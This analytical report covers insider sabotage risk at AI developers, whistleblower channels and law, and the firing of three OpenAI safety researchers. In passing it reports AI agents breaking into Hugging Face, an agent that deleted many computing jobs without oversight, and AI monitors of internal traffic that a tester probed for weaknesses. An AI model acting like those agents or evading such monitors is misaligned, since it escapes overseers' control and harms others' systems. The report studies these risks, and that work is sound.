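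Vetting people before they start work can reveal a false identity or an undisclosed tie to a foreign government. It can do little about employees who decide to cause harm only after joining, as most of the insiders in the British data did. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs. Vetting people for access to sensitive AI capabilities made the agenda but not its top ten. Protocols for auditing companies came seventh and tamper-proof hardware for weights came eighth. Three of the paper's researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the firm could profit from some of the recommendations.

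Handling departures carefully is inexpensive and better supported by evidence than most of these measures, given how often dismissed and former staff appeared in the American study of computer sabotage. A company should promptly end a departing employee's access, including shared passwords and accounts with suppliers, and treat the person decently while doing so. Resigning is a harmless way for an alarmed researcher to act on her beliefs, so it would be foolish to make it humiliating.

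### Security levels and the insiders they leave out

Most public discussion of AI developers' security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Its five security levels are defined by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers making a limited effort, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

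The scale gave companies and governments a common vocabulary. Google DeepMind has used it to recommend security for models with dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats SL4 as a rough yardstick for the most serious risks. But the RAND team was writing about the theft of weights, so a company could reach a high level and still have weak defences against an employee who corrupts a model without copying it. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent scale for integrity.

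Anthropic's standard for its most capable models, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), does not cover the insiders most relevant to ideological sabotage. The company originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, about a week before it first applied the standard to a model, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The 2025 policy defined "sophisticated" insiders as those who had continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, so an ordinary researcher might qualify.

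In its February Risk Report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to ai.rud.is, the company's August 2026 report again put these insiders out of scope, along with the most capable state attackers, and Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet meet that bar.

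Threats that are out of scope still face some safeguards. The August report lists ten controls on model weights, including two-person approval for access, physical security keys, limits on how much data can leave the network and a rule that only approved programs can run. All of these would hinder an insider, but most seem better suited to stopping someone from copying a model than to stopping someone who changes it in the course of normal work. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version, which is sensible but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strong the controls are.

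Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further than its own commitments. Once AI can do the work of a company's researchers, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would mean restricting everyone up to the chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations if other companies don't, because a careful company that paused might leave AI development to careless ones, which is also the reason alarmed employees give for continuing to work there.

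Anthropic's nearer-term plans are more concrete. Its roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, aims for "eyes on everything", which means keeping central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027. It will use AI to search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". By July 2027 it wants to have made most of a long list of improvements to its internal systems, to protect training as well as weights. It has also built small prototypes of research environments cut off from outside networks, partly to measure how much they slow people down. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

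Anthropic has stopped routinely testing samples of its training data for serious conflicts with the published principles that guide its models, after the tests found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That result is mildly reassuring about the data, but the tests were meant to find problems that an AI model could recognise, which might not include a careful insider's tampering. Routine inspections can also deter people even when they find nothing.

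Other companies have published less about how they guard against their own staff. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". The passage they cite from Google DeepMind's framework concerns models that might undermine human control, not employees. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but set no minimum standard. The European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to protect against insider threats. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers send the details of their defences to regulators in confidence, because publishing them could help the people they are meant to stop.

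Much of the visible effort targets foreign spies. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation published on 24 November, after the bugging case at OpenAI. According to the investigation, OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", while Anthropic had recruited people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Meta required even senior vice-presidents to get permission to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs, and that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

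Former intelligence officers know a lot about recruitment by hostile states and the theft of secrets. They have less experience with employees who act without a handler and aren't trying to steal secrets, because most of the American cases their profession has studied involve espionage or leaking. Turnstiles won't help much either, because a researcher who could corrupt a training run is allowed through them.

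### When AI agents do most of the work

All of these controls rest on the assumption that people do the work. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said its model Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of* (2026). If AI agents write the code, fewer people handle each change, and a colleague is less likely to notice something odd while working on the same file. One employee can also direct far more work than before, so a single person could do more damage.

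Delaney and colleagues add that powerful internal models could help a malicious insider do more harm than their own skills would allow. Some employees use versions without the usual safety filters for legitimate testing. The researchers suggest that companies count the people with access to such versions and test whether models refuse clearly harmful instructions from staff. Saboteurs have always had to worry about their colleagues, and a model that refuses to help them would be a new kind of obstacle.

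Automation can also make it harder to establish who is responsible, as an incident at Anthropic shows. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of running or queued computing jobs. No automated system was monitoring these agents, and the company learned of the problem only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident. Nobody has suggested that the employee meant any harm. If sabotage were suspected in a similar case, investigators would need a log to work out whether the fault lay with the person, the agent or an ambiguous instruction.

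Automation helps the defenders too, because an AI reviewer can read every change, however repetitive the work. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists, among other safeguards, monitoring of proposed code changes and of staff use of Claude's coding tool. By August, the company's AI monitors were reading all of some kinds of internal traffic and small samples of others, and passing about 50 suspicious cases a week to human researchers. The system looks mainly for misbehaving models, and it is far from complete. A tester from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking it and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

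Unlike a group of human reviewers, copies of one AI model are likely to all miss the same things. If somebody has corrupted the reviewing model or a close relative of it, the reviewer may also fail to report the sabotage. Using another developer's model for some of the checking would reduce this risk, as would keeping a person responsible for the most sensitive approvals. The net effect of automation on insider risk is hard to judge, but it probably lowers the risk at a company that reviews every change and raises it at one that lets agents work unobserved.

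### The arithmetic of looking for saboteurs

A company could try to identify dangerous employees before they act. Suppose it has 10,000 staff, two of whom would commit sabotage, and a test that catches 90% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test would flag 1.8 saboteurs on average and about 500 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person is a saboteur would be about 0.4%.

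The result is poor because saboteurs are so rare. The chance that a flagged person is a saboteur is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of staff who are saboteurs, *s* is the share of saboteurs the test catches and *f* is the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. For that chance to reach even 50%, the test could wrongly flag at most about 1 innocent person in 5,600. No known psychological or security test has an error rate close to that low. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

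| Assumptions, for 10,000 staff | Saboteurs flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 saboteurs, test as above | 1.8 | 500 | 0.4% |
| 8 saboteurs, same test | 7.2 | 500 | 1.4% |
| 2 saboteurs, flagged by two independent tests of this kind | 1.6 | 25 | 6% |
| 2 saboteurs, company flags everyone who fears extinction (40% of staff) | 2 | 3,999 | 0.05% |

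The second test helps only if it is independent of the first. If both tests respond to the same trait, such as outspokenness, the same innocent people will fail both. The last row assumes that both saboteurs fear extinction, which favors screening by belief, yet it gives the worst result. Dario Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so a company that treated signing it as a warning sign would have had to investigate him.

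A company using the test in the first row would flag about 500 people whether it employed two saboteurs or none, because the number flagged depends mostly on how easily the test raises an alarm. This also casts doubt on Delaney and colleagues' suggestion that a low number of flagged employees could count as evidence that a company is safe.

Controlling actions makes more sense than profiling beliefs, even though most alarms will still be false. If staff and their agents make a million code changes a year, ten of them malicious, a reviewer that catches 90% of the bad changes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 1,000 false alarms for 9 true ones. But someone can check a flagged change by reading code for a few minutes, whereas a false alarm about a person can end a career and may teach colleagues to keep their worries to themselves. The company can also block a suspicious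 change without deciding why anyone made it.

Defenders of insider-threat programmes can fairly reply that competent teams combine evidence of what people do with what they can access, rather than relying on a single crude test. Suppose that two of 10,000 staff are saboteurs, and that half of saboteurs but only 1% of other staff try to open systems unrelated to their jobs. Suppose the same proportions apply to a second sign, such as repeatedly trying to bypass a required approval. If the signs are independent, about one innocent person and an average of 0.5 saboteurs would show both. About a third of the people flagged would then be saboteurs, which is easily enough to justify a discreet enquiry.

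Choosing signs that are rare among innocent people produces the improvement, but it also means missing three saboteurs in four. The figures are also invented, because nobody has measured how often AI researchers do either of these things. Some of the signs in the critical-path model, such as lateness and arguments, are too common to work this way. The reply is most convincing when the signs are attempts to get around a control, but then the company is watching actions again. It is weakest against a calm saboteur who uses only the access her job gives her. To catch her, the company has to rely on a colleague to read her change before approving it.

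## Do channels for raising concerns lower the risk?

A reviewer may catch a careful saboteur, but a company is safer if no employee wants to damage its work. NPSA's guide and many people who recommend hotlines and whistleblower laws assume that staff who can voice their discontent are less of a danger. The hypothesis is that, among employees who think their organisation is doing serious wrong, those who believe they can say so, get a proper answer and keep their jobs are less likely to act outside the rules.

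The hypothesis is about what employees believe, so a hotline nobody trusts shouldn't help, while a manager who listens might help a lot. The hypothesis is also causal, so a correlation between trusting managers and following rules isn't enough to establish it. Contented employees probably do both, and a company can't make employees content just by setting up a hotline.

No study appears to have measured whether channels for raising concerns prevent ideologically motivated sabotage. The closest research covers theft, retaliation against employers, lawsuits and judgements of fairness, mostly among people with complaints about their own treatment.

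### Fair treatment and bad behaviour

*Retaliation in the Workplace* (1997), by Daniel Skarlicki and Robert Folger, comes closest to studying sabotage. Skarlicki and Folger asked 240 employees of a manufacturing plant to rate the fairness of their pay, the company's procedures and their supervisors' treatment of them. Co-workers reported how often these employees did things such as wasting materials or deliberately damaging equipment. Unfair pay was associated with retaliation mainly when employees also saw the procedures and their supervisors' treatment as unfair. This suggests that people will put up with a bad outcome if they think the process was fair.

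Jerald Greenberg came closer to testing cause in a 1990 study of a manufacturer that cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one plant, managers spent about 90 minutes explaining the cut, apologising and answering questions. At the other, they announced it in about 15 minutes. Theft rose at both plants but clearly more at the second, and it did not rise at a third plant where pay stayed the same. The workers had no say in the decision, so the respectful explanation seems to have helped. But the study covered only three plants, and some other difference between them could have produced the result.

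Employees who think their employer's procedures are fair tend to do less harm at work, but the relationship is modest. A 2001 meta-analysis by Yochi Cohen-Charash and Paul Spector found a correlation of roughly −0.3 between fair procedures and harmful behaviour, which means that perceived fairness accounts for about 9% of the variation in that behaviour between employees. Most of the studies also surveyed people only once, so the correlation may partly reflect employees who stole first and then decided that their employer was unfair.

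An experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, also from 1990, suggests that a channel for raising concerns may help even if it cannot change a decision. Students could comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, after he had set it, or not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who commented too late to affect the target thought it fairer than those who had no say. The students were judging only a work target, so the finding may not hold for researchers judging a technology they think may kill their children.

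Other research suggests that fair procedures matter less to people with strong moral convictions. In April 2000, US federal agents seized six-year-old Elián González from his relatives in Miami. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed a national sample of Americans before the raid, just after it, and again after he returned to Cuba with his father. People with strong moral convictions about where he belonged judged the fairness of what happened largely by whether it matched those convictions, and much less by how fair they had earlier thought the authorities were. Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler later re-examined this line of research and concluded that procedures still matter to such people. The dispute matters here because an employee who fears human extinction almost certainly has strong moral convictions, whereas the workers in Greenberg's plants were upset about money.

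Consultation can also backfire. Folger found in the 1970s that people who could give their views but kept getting unfair results could end up more dissatisfied than people who had no say. Psychologists call this the frustration effect. An employee who reports a danger and receives a form letter may feel it confirms her suspicion that the company doesn't take such concerns seriously.

### What hotline data can show

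The largest study of internal reporting is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020). They obtained more than a million reports from a company that runs hotlines for other firms. A one-standard-deviation increase in staff use of a firm's system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years. A rise in reports therefore may not mean that a company is getting worse.

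But Stubben and Welch could not assign hotlines to firms at random, and a well-run firm probably has both more trusting staff and fewer lawsuits. Their results also mainly concern harm that the firm does or allows. A hotline could reduce lawsuits by alerting managers to fraud, yet not change what employees do when their concerns are ignored.

Research on people who reported externally suggests that many would have preferred to settle matters internally. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 whistleblowers in fraud cases against drug companies. Of the 22 who had worked for the company concerned, 18 had first tried to fix the problem from inside. Edward Snowden said much the same about himself. However, internal reporting failed for all of these people, so their cases don't show how many others it satisfied.

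A direct test of whether trusted channels reduce sabotage is practically impossible. Suppose that one employee in 10,000 commits sabotage each year at companies without such channels, and half as many do at companies with them. A study with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need to observe about 70 cases. That would take roughly 900,000 person-years, or 45 years with 20,000 employees in the industry. The claim that whistleblowing channels prevent sabotage therefore rests on analogy, although the analogy is fairly good for employees with a grievance.

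### The "Right to Warn"

Before 2024, some AI employees could lose a lot of money by criticising their company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but that the law had given him little protection.

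In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, 11 of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers the signatories feared were legal.

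The letter asked companies to accept four principles. They would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They would provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. They would support open criticism, as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets. And they would not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

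OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial. The company pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its board's safety committee, Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. The following month, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI had used illegally restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements. Senator Charles Grassley then pressed the company to prove that it was not silencing staff, according to Press Herald's *senator joins growing calls for openai to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

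Since then, companies and lawmakers have made the most progress on the first principle. OpenAI released former employees from most of the non-disparagement terms, and Anthropic promised that any such clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns in public. Anonymous channels are now common, but most lead to the company rather than to an independent organisation. In the United States, there has been least progress on the last principle, protection for someone who publishes after everything else has failed.

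### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law to protect employees who report catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It prohibits developers from punishing covered employees, or using contracts to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees who report such a danger no longer need to show that anyone broke a law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

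The protection is also limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes contractors and may exclude an engineer who builds training systems. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who don't qualify if they report suspected lawbreaking. The AI act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can address the problem, but not disclosures to journalists or outside safety researchers.

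SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The company must tell the employee who made a report each month what it is doing in response, and must give its officers and directors a summary at least every quarter. If the research on fairness is right, the monthly update may be the most useful part because it obliges the company to answer. How seriously companies take this duty will depend partly on enforcement, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California as still deciding how to implement the act.

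European protection covers more people. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and it makes the employer prove that a penalty was not retaliation. It also protects someone who goes public, if the authorities have failed to act in time or the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. This public-disclosure protection is close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, and it is unclear how much it would help a researcher in San Francisco. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

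New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates no whistleblower protection. But the state's general labour law already protects workers, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body. It also protects those who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity. As written, the law protects a New York engineer outside the safety team better than it does her counterpart in California.

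The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced with senators from both parties in May 2025, would reduce these differences. It would protect employees and contractors across the country who report serious dangers from AI, even if those dangers are legal, and would stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection. In August 2026, Congress was still considering proposals, and Sayidali and colleagues urged it to expand them. The bill does not appear to have become law since.

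### What the companies promise

The published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are hard to compare because they have different purposes. OpenAI has a general policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's best-known commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the table uses the 2025 version. Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's code of conduct, which covers a wide range of misconduct, including bribery and harassment.

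| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | Managers, legal or personnel staff, or a hotline | The officer responsible for the policy, or the board if the report is about that officer | Managers, personnel staff or the ethics and compliance team |
| Anonymity | Available | Available | Available through a helpline |
| Retaliation | Forbidden | Company promises to protect people who report | Forbidden |
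| Outside contact | Recognises the right to report to government | Non-disparagement terms may not prevent public safety warnings | No separate rule for AI safety concerns |

Anthropic's channel is meant to catch breaches of its safety policy, so it suits a researcher who thinks the company has skipped a safety test it promised to run. OpenAI's and Google's channels accept a wider range of complaints, but the people who handle them may know little about AI risk. None of the three companies' reporting policies makes clear what employees may discuss with outside safety researchers, and a dispute over this became public in October 2026.

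### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the July hack of Hugging Face, an AI software company, by OpenAI's agents. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the statement *Pacing the Frontier* adopted. About a third of the statement's signatories worked at OpenAI.

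OpenAI reportedly began the investigation to find the source of a leak, after a September article described a design in its new Astra model that made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that was also examining the Hugging Face break-in. The same account says that security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and that some of the chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages.

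OpenAI said publicly that a thorough investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quoted an internal memo that read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

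The researchers responded with individual posts and a joint letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that the reason for his dismissal was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

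Wang said OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, that she had opened an executive's email. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

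They also deny in the letter that any of them leaked the Astra design. They wrote that they had no reason to, because the article undermined their efforts to persuade AI companies to limit models that people cannot monitor. Balesni had been discussing those limits with other companies. He said he had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and understood that senior colleagues supported the work.

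Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing secrets or harming its former employees' privacy. The researchers have described only the accusations they say they heard. Disappearing messages are weak evidence in either direction, since people use them to hide things but also out of ordinary caution.

Unclear rules may explain part of the disagreement. The researchers wrote in their letter that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". OpenAI's general rules on secrets could have been clear while its rules for talking to investigators were not, so somebody could have broken the secrecy rules while honestly believing that the rules on investigators allowed it. This would not explain the accusation against Wang, which had nothing to do with outside researchers.

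California's new law would probably not protect the conversations with METR or Greenblatt, since neither is a government authority or a manager. It might protect concerns the researchers raised inside the company, if those concerns met the law's standard of danger. If the researchers showed that raising such concerns contributed to a dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

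The researchers say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That is plausible, but nobody has published a survey, and three people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral judges of morale. Whether channels lower the risk depends more on what the remaining staff believe happened than on who was right. Staff who accept OpenAI's account have learned to follow procedure, while those who accept the researchers' account may have learned to keep quiet. Because OpenAI refuses to give details, employees must decide for themselves which account to believe.

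Earlier cases may influence that choice. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Although Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, disproving it is just as hard for a company.

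On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to say whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They asked for a reply by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

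Their letter also cites a *New York Times* report that two other OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The company went ahead despite the warning, and the danger turned out to be real. Neither employee is known to have broken any rule as a result. Still, their experience gives colleagues a better reason to lose faith in internal channels than the disputed dismissals do, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

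Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, took the dismissals as evidence that AI companies cannot police themselves (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026). His general point is strong, because a company that investigates complaints about itself has a conflict of interest. But an outside investigator would also have had to decide whether the three had mishandled secrets, and might have agreed with OpenAI.

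### When the objection is to the whole project

Reporting channels are designed to deal with breaches. If a manager has falsified a safety test, a report can lead to an investigation, a corrected result and perhaps a dismissal. But an employee who thinks nobody should build the technology is objecting to a strategy that is legal, approved by the board and funded by investors, so an honest compliance officer could agree with every fact in her report and still find no breach to investigate.

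SB 53 does not remove this difficulty. The act may protect her job if she can describe a specific and substantial danger, but it does not give her the power to stop the project. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but a developer can build a dangerous model without violating the act.

Channels for raising concerns probably work worst for the employees who worry security researchers most, would-be saboteurs who object to the whole project. They should help more with employees who have a grievance or have seen a particular safety rule broken. Both groups are likely to be more common than would-be saboteurs, so channels are worth having even if they do nothing about sabotage by people who object to the whole project.

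Governments have tried to solve the same problem for officials who object to lawful policy. The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. It lets diplomats send disagreements to the department's senior policy staff, who must give a substantive reply, and its rules forbid retaliation. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to urge military strikes against the Syrian government, and American policy did not change. The next year, about 1,000 signed a dissent against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. His press secretary said the signers should "get with the program" or go. Both messages reached the press, so the channel didn't prevent leaks.

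An AI developer could adopt the same duty to reply, so that an employee who argues that the company should stop training larger models gets a written answer from someone with authority over that decision. The answer would usually be no, but in Greenberg's plants a long and respectful explanation seemed to make a difference even though the pay cut went ahead. The employee might at least learn from a good reply what evidence would change the company's decision, which would give her something to work on within the rules.

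### Auditors, boards and the right to refuse

Outside auditors could make a report more credible by checking it. METR and Redwood's examination of the Hugging Face break-in established how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved, and the dismissed researchers counted that collaboration among their proudest achievements. Their first recommendation was that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, which the company says it will do. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make audits compulsory by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has divided the industry. An auditor that depends on the company for fees or access may hesitate to criticise it, so it matters who chooses and can dismiss the auditor.

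Employees also need to know what they may tell an auditor. A developer could name the evaluators its staff may contact, list the kinds of information they may share, provide an approved way to share it and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. This would protect the company's secrets and its staff. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI for such clear rules, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. If such rules had existed in August, either the three would have known they were breaking them or the company would have had less reason to suspect them.

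Direct access to the board would help when the complaint is about executives, because directors can overrule a chief executive and a compliance officer can't. At AI developers, however, the directors have usually approved the strategy the employee objects to, and they are busy and hear mostly from management. Access would be more useful if at least one director had the time and technical knowledge to question management's response to a complaint.

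The right to refuse a task can help an objector even when the company will not change course. New York's labour law protects some refusals, and doctors and nurses in many countries may decline to take part in abortions. An AI developer could let a researcher move to other work without losing pay or standing, as long as she refuses openly and gives reasonable notice. This would mainly help with moral injury, since she would no longer be helping to build what she thinks is wrong. It would do less for someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction, because a colleague would take over the task.

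Sometimes, though, an open refusal changes the result. In 2018 nine Google engineers reportedly refused to build a security feature that the company needed to win sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it. The engineers told their managers what they would not do, and the managers remained free to find someone else, change the plan or persuade the engineers.

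## What happens when dissent is treated as a security threat?

Google's managers treated the nine engineers as colleagues who disagreed with them, though they could have called in the security department. The US government was harsher with the radical environmental movement in the 2000s and began to treat arson, vandalism and occasionally protest as terrorism. Police and AI companies now face similar decisions about people who oppose AI, some of whom work for the companies.

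### Operation Backfire

In 2004 the FBI combined several unsolved arson cases in the American West into one investigation, Operation Backfire. It targeted "the Family", the group behind the fires at Vail and the University of Washington. The breakthrough came when Jacob Ferguson, who had helped set many of the fires, agreed to wear a hidden recorder while he visited old friends around the country and talked with them about the past. The first arrests followed in December 2005. William Rodgers, whom prosecutors considered a leader, killed himself in jail two weeks later.

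Ten defendants pleaded guilty in Oregon, and most agreed to give evidence against others. They had good reason to cooperate, because some had faced possible life sentences. Ferguson himself received probation.

Prosecutors also asked for longer sentences under a federal guideline called the terrorism enhancement. The guidelines give each crime an offence level and each offender a criminal-history category from I to VI. If the crime was meant to influence a government through intimidation, or to retaliate against it, the enhancement adds 12 levels and moves the offender to category VI, as if he had a long record. A first offender at level 20, the starting point for some arsons, has a recommended range of 33 to 41 months. With the enhancement, the range is 210 to 262 months.

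The guidelines are only advisory, and the judge, Ann Aiken, gave much shorter sentences than that. She applied the enhancement to only some defendants, because it depended on whether a particular fire was aimed at the government. Burning a federal building could therefore count as terrorism when burning a private slaughterhouse for the same cause did not.

The FBI used another informer to catch people before they had attacked anything. It paid a woman known as "Anna" about $65,000 to befriend Eric McDavid and two others in California. She found them a cabin, which the FBI had wired for recording, and pressed them to settle on a plan. A jury convicted McDavid of conspiracy, and he received a longer sentence than any of the Oregon arsonists. He was freed in 2015, after the government admitted withholding documents from his lawyers, including letters that could have supported his claim that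 Anna had entrapped him.

### The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act

In November 2006 Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which made it a federal crime to intentionally damage the property of a business or laboratory that uses animals, or to put people connected with it in fear of death or serious injury, in order to interfere with its work. The maximum sentence rises with the damage, from one year to 20 years, or to life if someone dies. The act exempts peaceful picketing and other expression protected by the First Amendment.

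It replaced a weaker law from 1992, which prosecutors had used earlier that year against six organisers of the American branch of the SHAC campaign. The organisers ran a website that published targets' home addresses and celebrated attacks on them, but prosecutors did not accuse the organisers of committing the vandalism themselves. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2009.

| Case | Defendants | Outcome |
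|---|---|---|
| Operation Backfire, Oregon, 2007 | 10 | 37 months to 13 years |
| SHAC's American organisers, 2006 | 6 | 1 to 6 years |
| Eric McDavid, 2008 | 1 | 19 years 7 months, of which he served about 9 years |
| Protests at Californian researchers' homes, 2009–2010 | 4 | Judge dismissed the indictment |
| Release of about 2,000 mink in Illinois, 2016 | 2 | 3 months and 3 years |

Prosecutors brought the last two cases under the 2006 act. The Californian defendants had chanted, chalked slogans and handed out leaflets, and the judge found that the indictment did not specify which of their actions were crimes. The two men in Illinois had clearly broken the law by freeing mink from a farm, but they had threatened nobody. They argued that it was unfair to call this terrorism, but an appeals court disagreed.

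### The "Green Scare"

Activists called the crackdown the "Green Scare", after the Red Scares, the American campaigns against suspected communists. In 2005 John Lewis, a senior FBI official, described the environmental and animal-rights movement as the country's "No. 1 domestic terrorism threat". The movement had killed nobody in the United States, while a bomb in Oklahoma City had killed 168 people ten years earlier. Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde argue that officials stretched the terrorism label to cover lawful protest and crimes that frightened no one.

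The Justice Department's inspector general supported a milder version of this criticism in 2010. He reviewed FBI investigations of several advocacy groups, including Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, and found no evidence that the FBI had chosen them because of their views. But he also found that some investigations had a weak factual basis, some went on too long, and agents had filed cases about non-violent civil disobedience under "acts of terrorism".

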